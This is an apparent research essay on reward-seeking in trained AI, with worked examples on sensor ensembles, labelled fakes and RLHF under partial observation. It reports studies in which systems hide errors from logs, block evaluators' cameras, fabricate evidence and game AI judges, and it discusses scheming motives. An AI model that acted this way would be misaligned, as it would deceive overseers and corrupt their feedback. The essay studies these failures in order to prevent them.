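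Cohen addresses these points in the Hear This Idea interview. He imagines an agent that plays each of a long series of unfamiliar video games 50 times. To do well, it has to work out what each game requires, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. The agent can interfere with that observation, whether or not we call it reward. He also asks whether a system could become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to. He considers evolution a slow, crude optimiser that has to wait for real events. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training process with a model of the world could simulate sperm banks and adjust the agent in advance.

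The video-game answer is good, but it covers fewer systems than Cohen suggests, because it applies only to agents that keep learning what their goal is while they act. A system that has finished training and receives no further reward has nothing to test, although Cohen thinks such systems will be of limited use. The question about trying is weaker, because if reward and task always agree in training, an agent whose only goal is the task can score as highly as one whose only goal is reward. The reward-seeker scores higher only where tampering is possible and increases reward.

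Some of the disagreement is about words. Cohen says a chess program "believes reward comes from winning", while others would say it just wants to win. He regards these as the same claim, but prefers his own phrasing because it draws attention to the enormous inductive bias this outcome requires. Turner would presumably answer that no such bias is needed if the agent never forms a belief about where reward comes from.

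### Which systems does each side describe?

Different agents would decide in different ways whether to hold up the sheet of paper. A simple model-free policy holds it up only if its existing habits happen to produce that movement, because it doesn't compare plans. The extra reward can reinforce the movement only once it has occurred. Turner describes this kind of agent well.

Cohen's agent computes the expected reward under each model and runs the test because the sum is positive. Turner accepts that some agents work this way, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable world and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. He doesn't think real systems become more like AIXI as they improve, and suggests that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation is search when it acts.

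Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, describes an agent in between. It plans with a model of the world but judges plans with a learned value function, an estimate of how good a plan is that training gradually brings into line with reward. The reward itself arrives only after the agent acts. *Reward Function Design* (2025) illustrates the difference with addictive drugs. Many people avoid them because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but the value function gives the plan to take it a low score, and people decide based on the value function. An agent like this could fully understand that putting paper in front of the camera yields reward and still not do it. If it tried this a few times, though, its value function would learn to rate the plan highly.

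So for Byrnes's agent, unlike Cohen's, knowledge isn't enough and experience is decisive. Early accidents therefore matter, and the same agent could end up as either side of the dispute describes, depending on whether it ever tried the paper.

The boundaries between these types are not firm. In an online exchange mentioned in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. That view deserves to be taken seriously partly because a training algorithm can produce a network that works differently from the algorithm itself. REINFORCE has no model of the world, but it can produce a network that plans if planning helps with varied tasks.

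Large language models have read about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. Turner now says that he hadn't understood this in 2022, when he argued that a system learns to pursue reward only if it already thinks about reward when reward arrives, and that a new system has no such thoughts. In a follow-up essay on TurnTrout, he withdraws that argument and considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did then. He also thinks that models may pick up the stereotype that smart AIs always chase reward and then conform to it, and that it would be easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward.

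He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, and he has set a standard for being proved wrong. A published result would have to show a system that, across varied tasks, chooses higher reward over doing the task more than 70% of the time when it can't have both. The system would also have to act on the reward signal itself, for instance by deceiving the process that assigns reward, without having been trained or told to maximise reward. Højmark and colleagues found growing sensitivity to the grader in snapshots of o3, which counts against the spirit of his prediction but doesn't meet his standard, because their test gave the model no chance to tamper. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misalignment of current models as somewhat incoherent but increasingly like a drive to perform well in training and evaluations.

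Even if Turner is right about reward, a system could still learn to fool its sensors. He classes hardcoded answers to unit tests as specification gaming and says that nearly all observed "reward hacking" is of this kind. Such answers still make the tests pass when the code doesn't work. A chain of events connects the food to the reward, from the camera image to the button press to the signal in the wire. A system could come to pursue any of these events, and Turner's arguments apply mainly to the last one.

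### What makes one goal easier to learn than another?

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen treats training as strengthening whatever leads to rewarded behaviour. Very different motivations can then do equally well. One system may pursue reward or something close to it. Another may pursue a distant aim of its own and collect reward to gain influence, which Mallen calls scheming. A third may have several narrower drives that together lead to high reward. If the reward is flawed, the motivation the developers intended does slightly worse than any of these. Mallen doesn't think this rules out the intended motivation, because training is never thorough enough to leave only the best performers, and many current models probably finish training without having tried some of the tricks that would have been rewarded.

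**Simplicity** is the consideration people appeal to most, but it can favour different goals. A single general goal such as reward may take less of the network to represent than many specific ones. On the other hand, "follow the rules" is shorter than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", which favours the intended goal. Byrnes rejects this second argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) because reinforcement learning can already handle exceptions. For example, the game-playing program MuZero can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. In his view, a preference for simplicity could decide between equally rewarded goals, but these two are not equally rewarded, because a system in training will sometimes break a rule unnoticed and benefit.

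A rough calculation supports him. Suppose describing the exception takes 20 extra bits, so that the plain rule starts out about a million times more likely. If a rewarded, unnoticed violation is 99 times more probable under the rule with the exception, as with the fakes in the earlier table, three such cases almost cancel the plain rule's advantage, and a fourth puts the rule with the exception ahead by about 90 to 1. Networks don't calculate odds like this, but the example shows that a few contrary cases can overcome a strong bias. If the system has never had an opportunity to cheat, as in the clipped phase of the apricot problem, there are no such cases. Both rules then fit the data equally well, and simplicity may decide between them.

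**What comes right before reward** also matters, because training has to assign credit among many earlier events. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes argues that a visible button press is an ideal target because it is conspicuous and comes immediately before every reward. He expects a few presses to be enough to make a brain-like AI pursue them. A "desire to be helpful" is much harder to instil because no single event in the training data corresponds to it. In the room with the sandwich, the press has the same advantage over the food. Byrnes considers hiding the button from the system, but he still expects the result to be an AI that tries to gain power.

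**Variety in training** may favour reward too. *Physics of RL* (2026) sets out a toy model in which a system's average reward on a task is

*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*,

where *p* is the share of attempts in which the system reasons about how to get reward, *A* is its average reward on those attempts, and *B* is its average on the rest. Training can raise the total by raising *p*, *A* or *B*. On a single task, *B* may improve so quickly that *p* never needs to grow. With many tasks, skills specific to one don't help with the others, but the habit of asking what earns reward does, so beyond a certain number of tasks it takes over. The rarer that habit is at the start, the more tasks this requires.

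The toy model assumes that reasoning about reward transfers better than task skills do, so it isn't evidence that this happens in practice. One commenter objected that arithmetic also carries over between tasks but isn't a form of reward-seeking. Mallen also objects that if developers use only a handful of reward functions, a separate drive for each might be enough, and a general interest in reward would add little.

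**Ease of computing** favours reward-seekers over schemers, who have to work out each time that getting reward serves their distant aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) similarly argues that reward is a simple goal which needs no extra reasoning about means, and adds that the same is true of several neighbouring goals. Simple habits are faster still. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* questioned whether speed is a bias at all, since slowness presumably counts against a way of thinking only when it lowers reward. Another commenter warned against a popular argument for scheming, that there are vastly more possible distant aims than ways to pursue reward. We can't conclude much from the number of possible goals unless we know how likely the network is to learn each one.

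**Existing concepts** may matter most for language models. Before reinforcement learning starts, such a model has learned what food is and what its developers are likely to want, and Mallen suggests that this could give the intended motivation a high prior. But as Turner's correction implies, the model has also learned what a grader is, so a goal that refers to the grader might take hardly any more bits to describe than the intended one. In that case, simplicity would probably matter less, and the thoughts active when reward arrives would matter more. Similarly, a system that answers questions could learn to report either what is true or what a person would believe.

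The order of events can override all of these. Mallen mentions a system that tries a trick early in training, gets caught a few times and never tries it again, although a subtler version would have been rewarded. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that a system may change its motivations by reflecting on them, a point Mallen regrets having omitted.

Developers control how long training lasts, but Byrnes sees dangers in both training longer and stopping early. Longer training fits a system's desires more closely to the reward, including the reward's errors. If developers stop early, the system keeps the desires it had at that point, which may extend to new situations in ways nobody intended. In the apricot problem, stopping before wax becomes available would leave the agent with whichever goal its inductive bias favoured.

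## Would more sensors or better-chosen examples settle it?

Trainers who don't want inductive bias to determine which goal the system learns can try to supply better evidence. They can check for food in more ways, keep one of the checks secret, show the system correctly labeled fakes, or have it ask when it is unsure.

### More sensors

Suppose a camera, a scale and a labeller each accept a random fake 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that a given fake passes all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. Engineers put several instruments for measuring the same quantity on an aircraft because chance faults rarely coincide.

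A system rewarded for passing the checks keeps the fakes that pass instead of picking fakes at random. If it searches through a billion designs, about 1,000 will pass all three sensors. Two more sensors of the same quality would cut the expected number to 0.1, but a search ten thousand times larger would bring it back to 1,000.

The search may also take far fewer tries, because the system can work on one sensor at a time. Suppose it sees each reading separately and can change a fake's weight without changing its appearance. It then needs about 100 tries each for the camera, the scale and the labeller, or about 300 in total instead of a million. Each extra sensor adds about 100 tries, whereas with random fakes it would multiply the number of tries needed by 100.

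Sensors' mistakes are seldom independent in any case. Developers often use language models as labellers, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study how often two of them accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

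If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains. In tests of 15 open-weight models, the correlation between two models' written answers was about 0.25. With that correlation, two sensors with 1% error rates would both accept about one fake in 390, compared with one in 10,000 if their errors were independent.

Mixing models from different families helped little. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' internal activity to judge claims, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading that activity, the share rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models carries only about two votes' worth of independent information.

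Better models may not fix this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar errors. A different kind of checker may not fix it either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge of another type.

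Nobody was trying to fool the models in those studies. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested an ensemble of judges against a model trained to score well with them. They trained a small language model on school mathematics problems and based its reward on the probability an evaluator model assigned to the answer being correct. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with further training while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

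Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. The experiment shows that a search can find weaknesses that several judges share. The evaluators were small models and probably easy to fool, so the result doesn't tell us how long a panel of today's best models would resist.

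A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) underlies this result. It covers a system trained on the average of *n* reward models, which are models that score answers in place of people. As *n* grows, the outcome approaches that of training on the average of all possible reward models of that kind, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. That limit is the true objective if the models' errors cancel out. But if they all score the replica as food, the average does too, and adding models brings training closer to the wrong target. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found several real cases of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent.

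More sensors can still help even if they can be fooled. They only need to make a convincing fake harder to produce than the real result, and a real sandwich, for example, is easy to make. Taylor and colleagues object that ever more elaborate sensors are unlikely to be enough for highly capable systems. Faking the result, as with the simulated sandwich they imagine, becomes more likely when the task is very hard.

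### A sensor held back from training

The search described above selects only for passing the sensors that affect the reward. Suppose the trainers also install a food-smell detector and keep its readings out of training. With the same 1% error rate, it would accept only about ten of the 1,000 fakes that pass the other three sensors. Its mistakes are again a matter of chance, because nothing has selected for them.

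This advantage wears off as the trainers use it. Suppose they discard every system that the smell detector catches and train another. If each new system makes fakes and has a 1% chance of getting one past the detector, the trainers will accept a cheating system after about 100 attempts on average. Machine-learning researchers face the same problem with test data, which stop being a fair test once people have repeatedly adjusted a model to do well on them.

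A capable system might also work out that the detector exists, for example from what it knows about the building or the trainers' past behaviour. If the trainers show the labeller all the readings, including the secret ones, the system may learn to predict every sensor and answer as a person who saw all the readings would. This may not be much harder than predicting the original sensors, and the system can predict a reading even for a sensor it isn't sure exists.

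Trainers can reply that a system can't target a specific detector if all its data predate the detector and contain no hint of it. That is a good reason to install sensors late and say little about them, but doing so offers less protection against a system that makes its fakes convincing in general. A replica with real bread on the outside would smell right whether or not anyone was checking.

Trainers could also ask a model about sensors that nobody has built. They could place cameras at random positions and angles, train the model to predict the image from each camera, and then have it predict what a camera behind the sandwich would show. That image might reveal a hollow back. But every camera in the training data existed, so the model's predictions for imaginary ones could be unreliable. And if the system tampers with every camera it finds, an accurate prediction for an extra camera would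 be the tampered image.

Trainers can also investigate afterwards, for instance by cutting the sandwich open. This works well when people understand the test, but if they need another AI system to design it, the test itself may produce misleading evidence.

### Fakes with correct labels

In the worked example with Bayes' rule, one correctly labelled fake did more to separate food from food-like readings than 10,000 ordinary cases did. Arbital describes a way to build on this in its toy problem, where wax apricots become available only after the trainers lift the limits on the agent's actions.

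The trainers widen the agent's range of actions in many steps, each of which adds a new and easier way to get the reward *R* without an apricot. In the early steps, the agent also receives a second signal, *Q*, which means "that was a fake way of obtaining *R*". Later the trainers switch *Q* off but keep widening the range. They hope the agent has by then learned to pursue the apricots that *R* was supposed to indicate, and will ignore new tricks that *Q* never flagged.

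The toy problem still rules out freezing the agent's learning as a solution, and it still requires that the agent at some point become able to interfere with *Q*.

In a remark on the page, Yudkowsky doubts that this would teach the agent to care about apricots. It might only teach the agent not to interfere with its own signals in a particular way. If somebody else started meddling with the reward button, he suggests, an agent that wants apricots should keep making them, but one that has only learned not to meddle would have no clear reason to. He still thinks the experiment is worth trying, and says that in the best case the agent would learn to identify the cause of its reward in order to solve the problem.

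His doubt is another case of underdetermination. "Put an apricot on the plate" and "get *R* by any method that *Q* would not flag" fit the early steps equally well. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when there is a trick that *Q* would miss, and the early steps contain no correctly labelled example of one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related limit for systems that answer questions. No training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The theorem rules out only certainty, so labelled fakes could still make the intended goal much more likely.

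The mathematics experiment gives some grounds for hope. Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented the collapse, which four evaluators had not stopped, by including the true answer in 1% of the evaluator's prompts. When they included it in 10%, accuracy remained stable.

The scoring rule may explain part of this. The reward was the logarithm of the evaluator's probability that the answer was correct, which falls steeply when the evaluator is sure an answer is wrong. Suppose empty assurances raise that probability from 90% to 99% on the 99% of problems that are unchecked, but a wrong answer on the checked 1% gets a probability of only one in a million. Averaged over all problems, the assurances add about 0.09 to the reward through the unchecked problems and subtract about 0.14 through the checked ones, so they lower the average reward.

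These probabilities are invented, but they show how rare checks can outweigh frequent small gains. The model also had no way to tell which problems the evaluator could check, and the checked problems were of the same kind as the rest. The example of food in a room is harder, because nobody can correctly label a fake that fools everyone.

### Asking when hypotheses disagree

In active learning, the learner keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far and asks a person to label cases that would rule some of them out. Taylor and colleagues describe a case where this would have helped. Tom Dietterich's laboratory had made microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied by day. A slide with one day's bug and another day's bubbles would have exposed the mistake.

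For the sandwich, suppose the learner considers four rules for when a case is good.

| Case | There is food | It looks like food | It weighs as much as food | It looks and weighs like food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sandwich | good | good | good | good |
| Photograph on the scale | bad | good | bad | bad |
| Rock as heavy as a sandwich | bad | bad | good | bad |
| Replica | bad | good | good | good |

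Asking for a label on the real sandwich is useless, because all four rules give the same answer. Asking about the replica is most useful, because the label "bad" eliminates every rule except the right one.

An active learner can ask about the replica only if it can think of it or find one. According to *Reliable prediction*, active learners may also end up asking people "weird" questions instead of informative ones, and one remedy is to draw questions only from a realistic range of cases. That could exclude the replica sandwich, which is a weird case but also the informative one.

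In KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, the learner doesn't choose its cases. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a version in which an adversary may pick every case. The learner must either give an answer within a set margin of error or say "I don't know" and see the correct label. Even one wrong answer counts as failure, and the chance of failure must stay below a set limit. The learner can also say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

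In the simplest method, the learner answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a question. Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with |*H*| hypotheses the learner asks at most |*H*| − 1 questions. In the sandwich example, the learner might encounter the photograph, then the rock, then the replica, and need three questions. This guarantee holds even when an adversary picks the cases, so unlike ordinary guarantees for learning from random samples, it also covers a system that produces its own fakes.

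Li and colleagues illustrate the best case with a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With 20 patrons there are more than a million possible groups but only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so a learner can predict every fight after at most 379 questions.

That efficiency depends on a small and simple set of hypotheses. For example, some rules call a case good only if certain features are all present, as in "it looks like food, weighs as much as food and smells like food". If there are *n* possible features, a learner that may guess makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, while one that must never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) questions. For 60 features, that means at most 61 mistakes or on the order of a billion questions. Neural networks can represent far more complicated rules than these.

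The set must also include the right hypothesis. If the learner in the table didn't have the rule "there is food", the other three rules would all classify the replica as good, and the learner would do the same without requesting a label. Taylor and colleagues mention a variant that relaxes this requirement, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for simple linear rules.

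Finally, the label has to be correct. A fifth rule could be that a case is good whenever the labeller would say so. For a replica that would fool the labeller, this rule and "there is food" give different answers, so the learner asks for a label, as it should. The labeller says "good", and the learner permanently deletes the right hypothesis, "there is food". Li and colleagues have methods that handle random label errors by asking repeatedly and averaging the answers, but averaging doesn't help if the same replica fools the labeller every time.

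### Making the hypotheses disagree

Neural networks don't come with a list of hypotheses, so researchers have tried to produce one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a way to train a network with several outputs that must all fit the labelled data but give different answers on a second, unlabelled set. A few extra labels then show which output to keep. The method was designed for data in which a misleading feature predicts the label perfectly, much as looking like food predicts being food when there are no fakes.

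The unlabelled set has to contain cases where the misleading feature points to the wrong answer. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that such methods depend heavily on this. They worked when the misleading feature was unrelated to the right answer in the unlabelled data, and got worse as those data came to resemble the training data. For the sandwich, somebody has to supply replicas but doesn't have to recognise them in advance. That makes the job easier, but it doesn't help while the system can't yet make the fakes that matter.

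*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) applied the idea to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs and other images. The images that caused the most disagreement did tend to be ambiguous. One was labelled "cowboy hat" but could equally have been labelled "comic book". Cases like that are good ones to ask a person about because a person can settle them at a glance.

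Ordinary ensembles, whose members aren't trained to disagree, are a weaker guide. In simulations in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026), checking the cases where members disagreed most caught fewer errors than checking the same number of cases where the ensemble's average prediction was most uncertain. The simulations used an idealised model of error, so the ranking may differ in real systems. Neither method sends reviewers a fake that every member confidently accepts.

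### Judging one place from another

One problem in reinforcement learning is that an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If the robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, the only evidence about the value of showering comes from the broken sensor. In their work on corrupted reward channels, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent also learn about a state while it is somewhere else. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

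Suppose there are two places, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false reports. An ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in the first place and 1 in the second. It can't tell whether both reports are true, the first place is really worth 1, or the second is really worth 0. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives the same report in both places: the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. That report could be false only if both places gave false reports, which the assumption rules out.

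Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in this way, in a finite expected time, if it can always get from any state to any other. They also assume that at most *q* states give false reports, and that all the others report correctly on every state they cover. Each state must then meet one of two conditions:

- The agent can observe its reward from at least one state that the designers have made safe from corruption.
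- The agent can observe its reward from more than 2*q* states.

The second condition works by majority vote. If *q* is 3 and seven states report on the shower, at least four reports are correct and agree with each other. For an agent that maximises its expected true reward, average regret per step then approaches zero. Without a limit on corruption, the No Free Lunch theorem applies again, because all the reports might be false in the same way.

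A finite time can still be very long. The bound in the proof is 4*D*·|*A*|^(2*D*)·|*S*|³ steps, where |*S*| is the number of states, |*A*| the number of actions and *D* the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the best route. For 100 states, four actions and a *D* of 5, the bound is about 21 trillion steps. The proof uses random exploration, so a sensible agent should need far fewer steps, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

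The conditions also show which sources of feedback are likely to help. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets them only if there is no corruption. An agent that infers what people want by watching them act does somewhat better, but it mostly learns about states it could soon reach. Everitt and colleagues construct a case where a corrupt state still misleads such an agent. They are more optimistic about careful human evaluations that the agent receives in the laboratory, and about stories, which the agent can receive almost anywhere and which can describe almost any situation. They think combining several sources is probably safest.

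How much this helps depends on where the false report comes from. A short-circuited sensor or a seized button misleads the agent only at that location, so reports from elsewhere can expose it. A wax apricot that fools people wherever they stand makes all of their reports wrong together, so taking the majority won't correct the error. The agent then needs the other condition, a place where someone can reliably tell wax from fruit, which could be anywhere that someone bites into the apricot.

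## What happens when the human labeller is the one fooled?

People who score an AI system's behaviour often can't check the result directly. When OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, the evaluators saw only video clips of its movements. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand learned to block the camera's view of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from that angle. The flat image made it hard to judge how far the hand was from the object. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators estimate depth.

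The lines gave the evaluators information they had lacked, but somebody first had to notice that the hand wasn't holding anything.

### How comparisons become a reward

The hand learned through an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method now used to train language models. People compared pairs of video clips instead of written answers, and a program fitted a reward function to their choices. Most new pairs were ones where the program's prediction of the better clip was uncertain. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

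To work back from choices to rewards, the program needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that a person picks clip A over clip B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*G*(A) − *G*(B)))).

Here *G* is the return, the total reward for everything that happens in a clip, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better clip. If β is 1, the person picks the better clip 73% of the time when it is worth 1 more, and 95% of the time when it is worth 3 more. We can also use the formula to infer returns from choices, so if the person picks A 73% of the time, A is worth 1 more. Enough comparisons therefore reveal the return of every course of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

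Training on people's choices works only if they choose based on how good the outcome actually was, but the robot hand's evaluators went by what seemed to have happened.

### Beliefs about what the camera missed

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, add this difference to the mathematics. The world goes through a sequence of states *s*, but the human sees only the observations *O*(*s*). From these, the human forms a belief, which gives a probability to each sequence that might have occurred, and then compares clips by their average return under that belief. Ordinary RLHF takes the human to have seen everything, so it ends up learning

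*G*obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) · *G*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all sequences *s*′, and *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) is the probability the human gives to *s*′ after seeing *O*(*s*). An agent trained on *G*obs learns to make things look good.

If *G*obs is higher than *G* for some sequence, the human overestimates it, and if *G*obs is lower, the human underestimates it. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the one that is really best:

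- In deceptive inflation, the human overestimates the policy's results by more on average than those of the best policy, and they also look better.
- In overjustification, the human underestimates the policy's results by less on average than those of the best policy, but they are really worse.

Overjustification means giving up too much to make a good impression. The paper's example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires an intention to mislead.

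Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose the policy that RLHF favours appears to have a higher return than the best policy but actually has a lower one. Then it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy, the average apparent return minus the average true return equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. This difference is larger for the favoured policy than for the best one, so the favoured policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The theorem describes what RLHF would learn from unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

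### A silent log

In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant works in a terminal and the human sees only the log. The assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics chips. Installing the drivers adds 1 point. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails, with even odds. The assistant can also suppress any error message by adding a few characters to the command. A hidden failure subtracts 1 more point because the human dislikes it.

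After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers are installed. The log would look the same if the assistant had stopped after installing them. Suppose the human assigns a 50% probability to each explanation, a hidden failure or an early stop.

| What the assistant does | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
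| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A logged failure gives a total of −4, which the human sees. A hidden failure gives −5, but the human averages that with the 1 for stopping early and estimates −2. Hiding a failure therefore looks 2 points better than logging it, though it is 1 point worse. As a result, RLHF favours the third row, which is deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious human would help only if they were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. But suspicion can also lead RLHF to reward bad decisions. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing correctly, so the assistant should stop after the drivers and collect its reward of 1. A human who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure would value that silent log at −4.4. A logged attempt at the installation averages −2.5, so RLHF teaches the assistant to make a nearly hopeless attempt just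 to show that it isn't hiding a failure, which is called overjustification. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of a simulated human, the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them at the point the theory predicted.

A real user who kept finding broken installations would grow suspicious. The model leaves out this remedy, because the human's belief stays the same however often the assistant hides errors. If the human knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, apparent and true returns would be equal on average. Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic, and it would require the human to know what the assistant does when nobody can see it.

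### What a correct model of the labeller leaves open

Ordinary RLHF fails partly because it makes a false assumption about what the human sees. Lang and colleagues ask what a program could learn if it knew the human's beliefs exactly. It still could not distinguish the true reward function from any other that gives every log the same average value under those beliefs. Two return functions produce the same feedback if they differ by a constant plus an element of what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity, ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. Here ker **B** contains the changes in return that average to zero for every log, and im **Γ** contains the returns that some assignment of rewards to states can produce.

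In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the command would have hidden an error. Suppose the human thinks the two kinds of success are equally likely. The feedback then determines only their average value, which is 10. They could be worth 10 each, or 20 with the error-hiding command and 0 without it. In the second case, hiding errors would be worth 8 on average and logging them −1.5. A program with a perfect model of the human could settle on either pair of values, and the second would train the assistant to hide its failures.

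If a labeller can't tell the sandwich from the replica, their label reveals only the average value of the two, weighted by how likely each seems. The value a model learns for each one again depends on its inductive bias.

Modelling the human can still help. In another example, the assistant can install NumPy, a library for the programming language Python, and the log shows nothing both when this succeeds and when the assistant doesn't try. Every other outcome is visible, so the program can work out the value of not trying. It can then combine that with the average value the human gives a blank log to calculate the value of a success that the log doesn't show, which leaves no ambiguity.

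Lang and colleagues compared the two approaches in four simulated cases. Ordinary RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all four, while the version that modelled the human's beliefs found the optimal policy in three. In one of those three, the theory still predicted ambiguity, and they attributed the good result to luck. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the human's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns. Specifying those beliefs in the first place is harder, because real people don't assign a probability to every possible history of a computer.

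### Language models trained for approval

The best-known experiment with human evaluators is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two language models with about 7 billion parameters, small and old by now. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. It was trained against one of two reward models, one built from people's judgements of such arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbots' answers. The other language model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

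People then judged outputs from before and after this training. The 35 people who evaluated answers had the passage and three minutes per question. The 10 who evaluated programs were students experienced in Python, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose.

| Setup | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
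|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training, the question-answering model was better at inventing evidence, including statistics, and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't being lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, correctness improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

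Wen and colleagues presented this as an accidental result of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that. They found that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable for the model in training. The reward model never saw the passage. When they repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could improve little except the model's persuasiveness.

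They then reran the setup based on general preferences, using a newer model with step-by-step reasoning and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because people with little time can't check a long text either.

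The critique is convincing about the word "standard", at least for the reading questions. It is weaker on the programs, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off and nobody reran the training. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The remaining result is narrower and fits the theory of partial observation well. Training against a judge that lacked the facts produced arguments that also fooled people who had the passage and three minutes to use it.

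### When the labeller is another model

More recent experiments mostly use AI judges, which are cheaper than people. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on those verdicts. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Training on the answer key instead of the verdicts raised accuracy slightly and didn't inflate the judge's verdicts.

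Accuracy was so low because Zhou had deliberately stopped the model from reasoning in writing. When it could reason, it got most problems right, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank to roughly 10 percentage points. A judge can't overstate a model's accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong, so the danger is greatest on tasks that the model mostly fails.

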